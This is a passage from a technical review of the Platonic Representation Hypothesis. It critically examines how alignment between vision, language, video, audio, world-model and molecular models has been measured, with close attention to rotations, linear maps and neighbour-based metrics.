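With 50,000 points and 64 dimensions, overfitting is too small to explain the excess, which probably arises because the linear map discards directions. The excess is small when the models agree well, but at a true correlation of 0.3 it is a third of the correct value.

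### Directions from one item to another

The main experiment of Shang and colleagues covers 25 vision transformers and 19 language models. For each pair of models, the team fitted a rotation on 10,000 items. On 10,000 others, it tested whether the step from item $i$ to item $j$ points the same way in both models:

$$\cos(a_i-a_j,\;b_i-b_j)$$

The items were captioned photos from Flickr30k or, in a second test, concepts such as "dog", each represented by an average over its members.

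| Items | Two vision models | Two language models | Vision and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and captions | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Concepts | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

A cosine of 0.31 corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees, while unrelated steps would be about 90 degrees apart. That cosine is also about two thirds of what two vision models reach, a larger share than mutual k-NN gives on WIT-1024. The scores rose with model size, and untrained networks scored near zero.

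The paper concludes that models share the directions between items but not the items' positions, because the cosine between the two models' vectors for the same photo or caption was only 0.19 to 0.36. Much of that contrast probably arises because the team added each model's average vector back in before comparing positions. The averages differ between models, which lowers the score for positions, but they cancel when one item's vector is subtracted from another's to get a direction. For centered vectors, the two measures should nearly coincide, because taking differences between random pairs doubles both the average inner product across models and the average squared length, so their ratio stays the same.

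The paper also calls its alignment rigid, but only the last step, a rotation, is rigid. Before rotating, the team reduced each model to its 500 largest directions and whitened the result, rescaling the vectors so that they varied equally along all 500. Stretching one model's vectors tenfold along one of those directions would not change the score, because whitening would undo the stretch. More generally, the score does not change under any invertible linear distortion within the 500 dimensions, so a high score does not show that two models agree on distances. The rotation does prevent the inflation seen in the synthetic test, since it cannot drop a direction.

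Using 20 directions instead of 500 also raised the score for photos, from 0.45 to 0.69 between vision models and from 0.31 to 0.43 between vision and language. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that the modalities agree best along their largest directions. Shang and colleagues did not compute mutual k-NN or CKA on the same vectors, so it is unknown whether their score would fall in the dense galleries where shared neighbours become rare.

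### What a linear map adds as models grow

As models get larger, their representations might become more alike, or they might only become easier to convert into one another with a linear map. Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026), in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, separated these possibilities using 16,384 galaxies that appear in both the Legacy Survey and the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey, which differ in depth, resolution and colour filters. They compared the vectors that 16 vision models from five families produced for the two images of each galaxy.

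It fitted a linear map from the Legacy vectors to the Hyper Suprime-Cam vectors on 13,107 galaxies, using ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. On the other 3,277 galaxies, the map roughly doubled the number of shared neighbours, raising the average mutual k-NN score with $k=10$ from 0.022 to 0.042. The chance level was 0.0031.

For each family, the team then fitted a line to the score against the logarithm of the parameter count. In all five families the line was steeper after mapping, by an average of 0.0072 for a tenfold increase in size (95 percent interval 0.0034 to 0.0111). Out of ten neighbours, that is less than a tenth of one extra shared neighbour. The difference was 0.0086 when the team first reduced all vectors to 256 dimensions, so it is not merely due to the regression having more dimensions in larger models.

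The result is weaker in the opposite direction. Mapping Hyper Suprime-Cam vectors to Legacy vectors steepened the line by only 0.0045, or 0.0010 when the team left out I-JEPA, a family with just two sizes. One survey's images may contain information that the other's lack, which could explain the difference between directions but not why the size trend almost disappears without that family.

The fitted maps were far from rotations. The gap between each map and the nearest scaled rotation was about 90 percent of the map's size. In the median case, fewer than 5 percent of the map's directions produced 90 percent of the gain in shared neighbours. These results are consistent with a map that keeps a small shared part and suppresses the rest.

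The main test compares one kind of model across two surveys. A second test is closer to the Platonic question because it compares models from different families on the same Legacy images, using 101 pairs. The average score was 0.050 before mapping, and a linear map raised it by 0.060 on average, with gains in every pair and in both directions. Hoy and colleagues conclude that scale improves linear recoverability more clearly than it improves agreement between the original neighbourhoods, and that this does not establish convergence on shared distances.

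### Vectors that change another model's output

Researchers can also insert a mapped vector into the receiving model and check whether it has the intended effect. Two studies from November 2026 do this using rotations without whitening, so their maps preserve angles and distances up to one overall scale.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compare how models act on their representations. They use the Jacobian lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced at Anthropic. For each word $t$, it gives a vector at a chosen layer $\ell$:

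$$v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the vector the output layer uses to score the word, and $J_\ell$ is a matrix of derivatives, averaged over many texts, that describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer. Among small changes of a given length, a step along $v_t$ does the most to make the model produce the word. In an image classifier, classes replace words.

Murphy and Brostow compared these Jacobian vectors for 1,456 words across 23 language models from five families. Debiased CKA between models of different families rose from 0.50 in the first block of layers to 0.78 in the late ones. The output vectors $u_t$ alone gave 0.64, so most of the agreement comes from them, and the layers in between add to it. Ordinary activations reached 0.76, or 0.88 after clipping extreme values, so the similarity can be measured without the Jacobian vectors.

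To test the effect of size, the researchers fitted a regression to all pairs of language models from different families, with a separate intercept for each combination of two families. They measured the size of a pair as the average of the two models' log parameter counts. CKA in the late layers rose by 0.052 for each tenfold increase in size (95 percent interval 0.022 to 0.087). Most of that increase came below about one billion parameters, and alignment levelled off above that.

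For the comparison with vision, Murphy and Brostow used 19 classifiers trained on ImageNet photos and class numbers, without any text. They fitted a rotation on just under 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. The scores show how much adding a vector raised the target class or word relative to the alternatives, in natural-log units:

| Vector added | Language model to image classifier | Image classifier to language model |
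|---|---|---|
| Rotated from the other model | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Mapped by ridge regression | 3.68 | 3.66 |
| The receiving model's own | 13.5 | 15.7 |

A rise of 3.1 multiplies the odds of the target by about 20, and the effect was positive in all 437 pairs of models. The models have therefore learned compatible relations among object classes from very different data.

In the table, the rotation achieves about 85 percent of what the linear map achieves, but both fall far short of the receiving model's own vector. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, which says that language and vision models "agree approximately up to a rotation". The gap between the two maps may be small partly because there was little data. With so few class names, the researchers' tuning procedure selected a heavy penalty for the regression from classifiers to language models, which pushed the linear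 map towards the rotation. More examples might widen the gap.

About two thirds of the effect also extended to closely related classes, so a rotated vector for one breed of dog would tend to promote other breeds. But the agreement goes beyond broad categories. The language models and classifiers had a chance-corrected neighbour score of 0.245 on 161 class names, compared with 0.068 when the researchers shuffled names only within categories. That control is stricter than an ordinary shuffle, though ten neighbours out of 161 names is still a broad neighbourhood.

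The result depends on training with labels. Murphy and Brostow added a linear classifier to DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels, and computed the same vectors. Their neighbour score with language models was 0.140 and fell with model size. The same networks with random weights and a newly fitted classifier scored higher, at 0.174. The activations of the trained DINOv2 and DINOv3 networks did align with language models, at 0.215. Human class labels may supply part of the structure that the ImageNet classifiers share with language models.

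*DuoJEPA* (2026), which translates between self-supervised networks for different modalities, also found that an unconstrained linear map did at most slightly better than a scaled rotation. This comparison gives little information about how much of the two spaces either map leaves out.

### Moving a fact between language models

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, tested whether one language model can use another's vector to recall a fact. Their procedure has four steps:

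1. Take the donor model's vector at the word "France", from a layer chosen in advance on separate facts.
2. Rotate it into the recipient's space and multiply it by one global scale factor, after adjusting for the two models' average vectors.
3. Give the recipient the prompt "The capital of Germany is", and replace its vector at "Germany" with the mapped one.
4. Check whether the recipient answers "Paris" instead of "Berlin".

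The study covers 12 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, in 20 pairs. The team used 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors, and fitted each map on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models knew. On new subjects, the swap produced the donor's answer in a median of 41 percent of cases. Inserting the recipient's own vector for "France" gave a median of 55 percent, so the rotated vector did about three quarters as well. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2 percent.

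Maps less constrained than a rotation seldom did better. Ridge regression did significantly better than the rotation in one pair and worse in 11. Part of this disadvantage came from the length of the mapped vectors. Once the vectors were rescaled, ridge regression was better in four pairs, worse in three and indistinguishable from the rotation in 13. A small neural network trained as the map did better than the rotation in one pair and worse in 11.

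Closely related models do not account for the result. The median is 43 percent for the nine pairs in which both models come from the same family, such as two sizes of Qwen2.5, and 40 percent for the other 11 pairs.

This is strong evidence that language models arrange the subjects of facts in similar ways. The test of geometry is lenient, however, because the recipient may only need a vector that is closer to "France" than to other countries. The test also used only facts that both models could already recall, which excludes the knowledge on which they differ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) treats the result as evidence for the hypothesis across datasets, modalities and training methods. But Cheng and colleagues tested only language models, so their result does not show whether a vision model would fit the same rotation. A high transfer rate at one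 point in time also does not show that models are becoming more alike.

### Translation without matched items

Fitting the maps so far required matched items. If two spaces have the same shape, it should be possible to find the map from the shapes alone. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. They trained their method, vec2vec, on a million vectors from one model and a million from another, computed from different texts. It learned to produce translations that resemble the target model's own vectors, return to their starting point when translated back, and preserve the distances between items.

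For each translated vector, the team checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the target model's vector for the same text. For vectors translated from the Granite model to the GTE model, the closest candidate was correct 95 percent of the time. The average cosine similarity of 0.87 is less informative, because a baseline reached 0.85 with almost no correct matches. Accuracy for this pair fell to 8 percent on medical records, which differ from the training texts, but some pairs of closely related models stayed at 100 percent. Training was unstable, so the team kept the best of several runs.

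A linear map is enough for the translation. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, grouped each model's vectors into clusters, then paired clusters across models by comparing how similar each was to the other clusters in its own model. Dar then fitted a rotation to these rough pairs and refined it repeatedly, ending with a nearly orthogonal linear map. The method matched or exceeded vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 vectors instead of two million.

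A rotation found without pairs is better evidence of shared geometry than a linear map fitted on pairs, because the clusters have to be matched from distances alone. But Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to models with the same training objective and modality. Hoy and colleagues trained a nonlinear network to link the two galaxy surveys without pairs, but its neighbour scores of 0.012 to 0.023 were no better than the 0.022 they had measured before any mapping. Schnaus and colleagues matched photos and captions without pairs, also much less precisely than text models have been translated into one another.

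### Shared information or shared geometry

Suppose two models both encode the colour and shape of every object, but one separates objects mainly by colour and the other mainly by shape. A linear map can recover one arrangement from the other almost perfectly, even though an object's nearest neighbours differ between them. Linear recoverability therefore shows that two models encode some of the same information in compatible forms. This is a substantial finding, because a model could have encoded the information in a way that no linear map can recover, but it does not establish Huh and colleagues' claim that the distances themselves converge.

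A rotation supports the stronger claim if it works on new items and recovers most of what the receiving model contains. Between language models, a rotation comes fairly close to doing this. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in an idealised case, training can produce representations that agree up to a rotation, and the transfer of facts suggests that something similar holds approximately for real language models. Between vision and language models, a rotation carries over only about a fifth of the effect of a model's own vector, and a full linear map does little better.

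Convergence also requires the shared part to grow with capability. The evidence for this is a small gain in the galaxy models and a rise among language models that mostly ends near one billion parameters. Researchers could test it for vision and language by fitting both kinds of map on a large set of captioned photos, using language models of several sizes, and comparing the held-out scores with those of same-modality pairs. WIT-1024 is too small for this because many language models have more dimensions than it has items. If the linear map improved with model size but the other map did not, larger models would be sharing more information but still arranging it differently. So far, fitted maps support convergence on similar geometry among language models, but only partly shared information between language and vision.

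## Tests in audio, video, molecules and proteins

Huh and colleagues stated their hypothesis for neural networks in general but tested it on photos and text. If models converge because their data come from the same world, language models should also align with models of video and sound, and models that read molecules in different formats should align with one another. Tests of these predictions have the same measurement problems as the image tests. The largest study of scientific models raises another problem, which is that models can look alike because they fail in the same way.

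### More frames and more captions

*Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 121 vision and language models, mainly on two sets of 1,024 captioned videos. In one set, taken from the VATEX dataset, the clips last about ten seconds and each has ten English captions of about 15 words, written by different people. The team followed the 2024 protocol, using mutual k-NN and a search over layers.

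With one caption per video, DINOv2 had an alignment score of 0.18 on a single frame when paired with the best language model outside the Gemma family. Gemma 2 raised the best single-frame score to about 0.206. Averaging an image model's vectors over eight frames gave about 0.223. The highest score came from VideoMAEv2, a video model that learns by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled clips. Adding more frames and captions raised alignment to nearly 0.4 in some cases, without any change to the models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that sparse test data explain much of the low alignment measured in 2024.

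Extra captions add detail, but they also average out each writer's wording. By Balestriero and LeCun's estimate, the scene determines a fraction $\rho=0.608$ of a small next-token encoder's vector. If wording varies independently between writers, averaging $m$ captions raises that fraction to

$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

which is 0.94 for ten captions. Zhu and colleagues joined the captions into one text and averaged over its tokens, which should have a similar effect. The same averaging would probably make two language models agree more, so we can't compare the 0.4 directly with the ceiling of about 0.5 for single Wikipedia captions.

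These gains also don't show that the models represent motion in the same way. Averaging eight frames gives the same result in any order, so the rise from 0.206 to 0.223 comes from the extra frames showing more of the scene. VideoMAEv2 processes frames together and could use their order, but its lead might come from its training data. Playing the clips backwards would help separate these explanations. If alignment with the captions stayed the same, the order of events would contribute little to it. Zhu and colleagues report that current video and text models struggle to tell apart hard negatives, which are deliberately similar examples.

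### Calibrated scores for video

Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration to 1,024 videos from PVD, another captioned collection. They compared four sizes of VideoMAE, the predecessor of VideoMAEv2, with the three language model families from the 2024 study. All four VideoMAE models had further training on Kinetics, a dataset of videos labelled with human actions.

Between video and language models, calibrated CKA showed no trend with model capacity. Mutual k-NN rose clearly with language model capacity, but only for the two largest video models. Gröger and colleagues suggest that the smaller video models limit alignment however good the language model is. If so, a test with one weak encoder could show no trend even if the convergence hypothesis were true.

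The action labels complicate the comparison with images, because training on Kinetics raised neighbour agreement by itself and the Kinetics labels are categories that people chose and named. *From Plato to Aristotle* argues that calibrating the best layer pair can remove a real trend, which could explain the missing trend in CKA.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* repeated its own analysis on 143 pairs of visual and language models, also using PVD. All 143 pairs scored significantly above shuffled data on shared neighbours and on shared spanning-tree links. Requiring the lengths of shared links to match reduced the scores somewhat more than it had for photos:

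| Strictness $\tau$ | Neighbours: photos | Neighbours: video | Trees: photos | Trees: video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 79.4% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 29.3% | 34.9% | 29.1% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 4.2% |

The percentages show how much of the average unweighted score remained. The trend with model size also flattened again as the test became stricter.

This is only partly a test of video, because just three of the 11 visual models process video. The other eight are versions of DINOv2 and CLIP that received only the middle frame, so 104 of the 143 pairs repeat the image test on new pictures. Of the three video models, all versions of VideoMAE, only the largest was trained on Kinetics labels, so its higher alignment could come from its size or from the labels.

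### Galleries of 100,000 videos and sounds

Koepke and colleagues tested whether agreement on video and sound is as coarse as they had found it for images. They kept about 1,000 items as queries and enlarged the gallery from 1,000 items to 100,000. For video they used the VideoMAEv2 encoder and the PVD dataset, and for sound the Dasheng encoder and captioned clips from LAION-Audio. The language model was Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

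As with images, alignment fell as the gallery grew when $k$ was small and fixed, but stayed stable, as expected for any two models, when $k=n/100$. Scoring two audio encoders, or two video encoders, in the same galleries would show whether the fall is again much steeper across modalities than within one.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether better language models align more closely with video and audio, using galleries of 1,000 items. Alignment with the video encoder rose slightly as language models improved, but the trend for audio was essentially flat. Fine detail does not explain these results, because the galleries were small and the trend for images is clear at the same ratio of neighbours to items.

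The team suggests that the audio captions are too terse. For images, Herbst and colleagues find that the trend continues among newer language models as long as the captions are clean and informative enough, which fits this explanation. The plateau Koepke and colleagues saw on WIT-1024 may therefore be partly due to its captions.

The audio encoder may also limit alignment. Koepke and colleagues used only one, and in the video test by Gröger and colleagues the trend disappeared when the encoder was too small. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with prompts to "hear", further training on sound labels made an audio encoder align much better with language models. Scoring detailed captions for the same clips against several audio encoders would show whether the captions or the encoder limits alignment.

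*Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025) finds that audio models that did better at tasks such as recognising sounds and music genres also matched recordings of activity in the auditory cortex more closely. This doesn't contradict the flat line found by Koepke and colleagues, because they varied the language model and this study varied the audio model. The study also compared two systems that process sound, so captions could not limit the result.

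### Models that predict the next state

World models are networks that predict how an environment will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such models on five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze and moving a rope. Each model had a fixed image encoder and a six-layer predictor that learned to forecast the encoder's next output. The team varied the encoder and compared the predictors' internal vectors using mutual k-NN.

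The reference was the predictor built on the smallest DINOv2, which planned well across the tasks. Over ten rounds of training, the predictors built on SigLIP and MAE became more similar to it in most tasks, while the one built on a ResNet stayed very different. The encoders were already somewhat similar to each other. After one round, however, most predictors were less similar to each other than their encoders were, and their similarity often rose again by the tenth round. The similarity between predictors therefore did not simply come from the encoders.

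Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trained networks to connect them. In the maze, the combined models succeeded in 72 to 90 percent of attempts. In a harder task with a wall, combinations of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded in 62 and 64 percent of attempts, but combinations that began with MAE layers almost always failed. Because the connecting networks are nonlinear and trained, success shows that the layers contain compatible information but doesn't show that they arrange it similarly.

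The evidence for convergence is limited. All the predictors share a design and were trained on the same simulated data. When the team extended training to about 50 rounds, the ranking of the models largely held, but similarity did not keep rising.

### Strings, atoms and proteins

Molecules allow a cleaner comparison between modalities than photos and captions do. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in notations such as SMILES and SELFIES. In SMILES, ethanol is "CCO", for two carbon atoms and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left implicit. Some networks learn from millions of these strings. Others, called machine learning interatomic potentials, take the element and 3D position of every atom and predict the structure's energy and the force on each atom. They learn from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are much slower to run than the networks.

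Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Many of the 59 are variants of the same few models, including 19 versions of two interatomic potentials, Orb V3 and EquiformerV2, and nine entries for three general language models with different prompts or inputs. Another entry is a random baseline.

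The team used five datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Main use in the study |
|---|---|---|
| QM9 | Small organic molecules | Comparing string models with 3D models |
| OMat24 | Inorganic materials, many with displaced atoms | Structures familiar to the 3D models |
| sAlex | Inorganic materials at equilibrium | Varying the neighbourhood size |
| OMol25 | Molecules, many of them large and complex | Structures unfamiliar to most 3D models |
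| RCSB Protein Data Bank | Proteins with measured structures | Comparing sequence models with structure models |

They sampled 50,000 structures from each and took each model's last hidden layer, averaging over atoms where necessary. They did not search over layers, which would have inflated their scores.

Their main score was CKNNA with $k=25$. They also used information imbalance, explained below, and distance correlation, which centres the two models' tables of pairwise distances and correlates them. They estimated each representation's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables needed to describe where its points lie.

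On QM9, models that read the same kind of input aligned strongly. String models also aligned with 3D models, most strongly with Orb. These scores were lower, but still above the highest that Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models. General language models given SMILES strings aligned with the 3D models about as well as the specialised string models. When Qwen3, one of the general models, received a written list of atomic coordinates instead, its representations were close to noise.

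For proteins, models of amino acid sequences and models of 3D structures aligned nearly twice as strongly as the best string and 3D models of small molecules did. Edamadaka and colleagues explain this by citing evidence that large sequence models implicitly learn how proteins fold. However, ESM3 and ProstT5 each appear twice in the list, once as a sequence model and once as a structure model, and each was trained on both kinds of data. Like those of CLIP's two encoders, their representations of the two modalities were not learned independently. The Protein Data Bank also contains many entries for the same or nearly the same protein, which can raise neighbour scores just as duplicate photos do.

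On QM9, string and 3D models agreed less with each other than models of the same kind did. Missing information is a weaker explanation for this gap than for the gap between vision and language models on photos and captions. The team notes that a SMILES string contains most of the relevant information about a QM9 molecule, because the molecules in that dataset are close to their lowest-energy shapes. Different training data remain a plausible explanation, since most of the 3D models had learned from inorganic materials.

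### Chance, composition and neighbourhood size

The large samples mostly remove the inflation of CKA seen on WIT-1024. With 50,000 items, noise in layers of 4,096 neurons gives a CKA of about 0.08 instead of 0.80. For CKNNA, the chance level of neighbour overlap is 25/49,999, or 0.0005.

Distance correlation needs more care. In the form the team used, the reasoning that gives $d/(n+d)$ for CKA gives roughly

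$$\frac{4d}{n+4d}$$

for noise with $n$ items and $d$ neurons. For 512 neurons, that is about 0.04 with 50,000 structures but 0.67 with 1,000. One of the plots showing convergence uses distance correlation and describes its data as 1,000 structures from QM9. If the correlations come from only those structures, the chance level could be substantial, although trained layers vary along fewer directions than noise and so have a lower one.

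Edamadaka and colleagues included a random baseline but did not shuffle the pairing of structures. An ordinary shuffle would change little at this sample size, and it can't show whether agreement is limited to crude groups. For molecules, these groups probably share a chemical formula, because both the string "CCO" and a list of atomic coordinates show which elements a molecule contains. With 200 molecules per formula, agreement on the formula alone would give an overlap of about 13 percent, more than 200 times chance. Shuffling molecules only within each formula would test for agreement beyond the formula.

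The neighbourhoods contain 0.05 percent of the items, compared with 1 percent in 2024. The team also varied $k$ from 2 to 2,500 on sAlex. CKNNA rose with $k$, but the ranking of model pairs hardly changed. This is reassuring about agreement between 3D models, but it doesn't show that agreement between string and 3D models is equally robust, because sAlex consists of crystals, which the SMILES models can't read. Among vision and language models, the pairs whose agreement fell sharply in dense galleries were those from different modalities.

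Local and global similarity, measured by CKNNA and distance correlation, also rose and fell together across pairs of models on QM9. This is compatible with the results of Gröger and colleagues, who found that local similarity rose with capability in vision and language but global similarity did not. Two versions of Orb will score higher on both measures than a language model paired with a 3D potential, so the measures can correlate strongly across pairs even if only one of them rises with capability.

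Similar intrinsic dimensions are even weaker evidence of convergence. The estimates were about 5 for QM9, 8 for sAlex and 10 for OMat24 and OMol25, with little variation between most models. The estimator compares the distances from each item to its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically about 15 percent farther away than the first in five dimensions, and about 7 percent farther in ten. The estimate measures how complex a representation is, but not which items are close together, so two models can have similar intrinsic dimensions even if their items have different neighbours.

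### Similarity to the best model

To test for convergence, Edamadaka and colleagues plotted each model's error in predicting energies against its similarity to the best-performing model. On OMat24, that was UMA Medium, an interatomic potential with 1.4 billion parameters. Because the models had learned from calculations with different reference energies, the team first removed the part of each energy that the atom counts alone predict:

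$$\Delta E(x)=E(x)-\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}(x)+b\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}(x)$ counts the atoms of each element in structure $x$, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ come from a linear fit. A model's error is the average difference between its $\Delta E$ and the true one. This correction removes most of the effect of composition from the errors, but it was not applied to the alignment scores.

Models with lower errors were more similar to UMA Medium. The trend also appeared within model families, for example across versions of EquiformerV2 with 31 to 154 million parameters, trained on the same data. On QM9, the most accurate model was a version of Orb V3, and the other models were more similar to it when their errors were lower.

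Comparing every model with the best one is partly circular. If models with similar representations make similar predictions, those closest to the best model will tend to have low errors, even if equally good models with quite different representations are possible. Models that are similar to the best one also need not resemble one another. If two models each have a distance correlation of $s$ with the best one, their correlation with each other must be at least $2s^2-1$. This bound is 0.62 when $s=0.9$, but it is negative when $s=0.6$ and so doesn't guarantee any similarity. The 2024 comparison of 78 vision models avoided this problem by averaging over pairs of models with similar ability.

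Training data are another possible cause. According to the team's list, 15 of the 34 models that read coordinates were trained on OMat24, including UMA Medium. Training on OMat24 should lower a model's error on that dataset and make the model more like UMA Medium. The study found that models trained on the same data resemble one another more than models with the same architecture do. The trend within EquiformerV2 is better evidence because it compares models trained on the same data, but it covers only three model sizes for each training set.

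The small-molecule model MACE-OFF is an exception. It predicted energies well on QM9, but its representations had little in common with those of Orb V3, UMA or the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a local optimum, a solution that works for these molecules but doesn't generalise, and cite Orb V3's much better results on a broader chemical benchmark. But MACE-OFF was trained on molecules and Orb V3 on materials, so the difference may again come from training data. The claim that strong models converge becomes hard to refute if a strong model with different representations can be called a local optimum without independent evidence, such as results on a broader benchmark.

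### Agreement on familiar and unfamiliar structures

The study's most useful finding for the wider debate is that models can have similar representations whether they perform well or poorly. Edamadaka and colleagues report that strong models represented the familiar materials of OMat24 similarly, while weak models differed from the strong ones and from one another. On the unfamiliar molecules of OMat25, nearly all models performed poorly but represented the molecules in much the same way. Models with the same architecture were the most alike on these molecules, whereas shared training data mattered more on the familiar materials.

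Suppose several models trained on crystals are given large organic molecules and represent little about them except the number of atoms. Their representations would all order the molecules by size and be almost perfectly similar, but would not contain enough information to predict a molecule's energy. The high similarity would reflect a shared failure, which resembles Usama and Chang's finding that language models were often more alike on problems that most of them failed.

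The team measured this with information imbalance. For each item, one finds its nearest neighbour in model $f$ and looks up how that neighbour ranks by distance in model $g$. With $n$ items,

$$\Delta(f\to g)\approx\frac{2}{n}\,\big\langle r^{g}\mid r^{f}=1\big\rangle$$

where $r^f$ and $r^g$ are the ranks in the two models and the brackets denote an average. The result is near 0 if neighbours in $f$ are also close in $g$, and near 1 if their ranks in $g$ are random. The measure has a direction. If $f$ records both shape and size but $g$ only size, neighbours in $f$ will also be close in $g$, but neighbours in $g$ may be far apart in $f$.

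A low imbalance does not require the same nearest neighbours. If an item's nearest neighbour in $f$ ranks 500th among 50,000 in $g$, the imbalance is only 0.02, even if the two models share no neighbours at $k=25$. This helps explain why models looked more alike on the unfamiliar molecules than on OMat24 by information imbalance and distance correlation, but less alike by CKNNA. In the collapse, therefore, models become more similar in their broad arrangement of molecules but still differ in which ones they place close together.

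Parts of the interpretation go beyond the measurements. The text describes the scattered pairs on familiar data as weak performers because they are dark in a plot, but the caption says that the colours show similarity scores, not performance. Information imbalance compares models only with each other. Two identical representations score 0 whether they contain everything about a molecule or almost nothing, so the claim that the shared representation contains little information depends on the models' high errors. OMol25 also differs from OMat24 in more than familiarity. If OMol25's molecules vary widely in size, models might agree on the molecules' broad arrangement even if they represented the molecules well.

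The two regimes also cast doubt on the study's evidence from QM9. Edamadaka and colleagues call QM9 unfamiliar to these models, so they plot convergence there with distance correlation instead of CKNNA. But they also say that high global similarity on unfamiliar data can mean shared failure. The errors on QM9 do fall as similarity rises, which is evidence against a simple collapse, but the similarity score alone cannot distinguish convergence from shared failure.

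One could test for the collapse directly by training a simple predictor on each model's vectors for OMol25 and measuring how well it predicts energy, size and composition. If it could predict size and composition but little else, that would confirm the collapse. UMA allows a further check because it was trained on OMol25. If the other models have lost information that UMA keeps, neighbours in UMA should be close in the other models more often than neighbours in those models are close in UMA.
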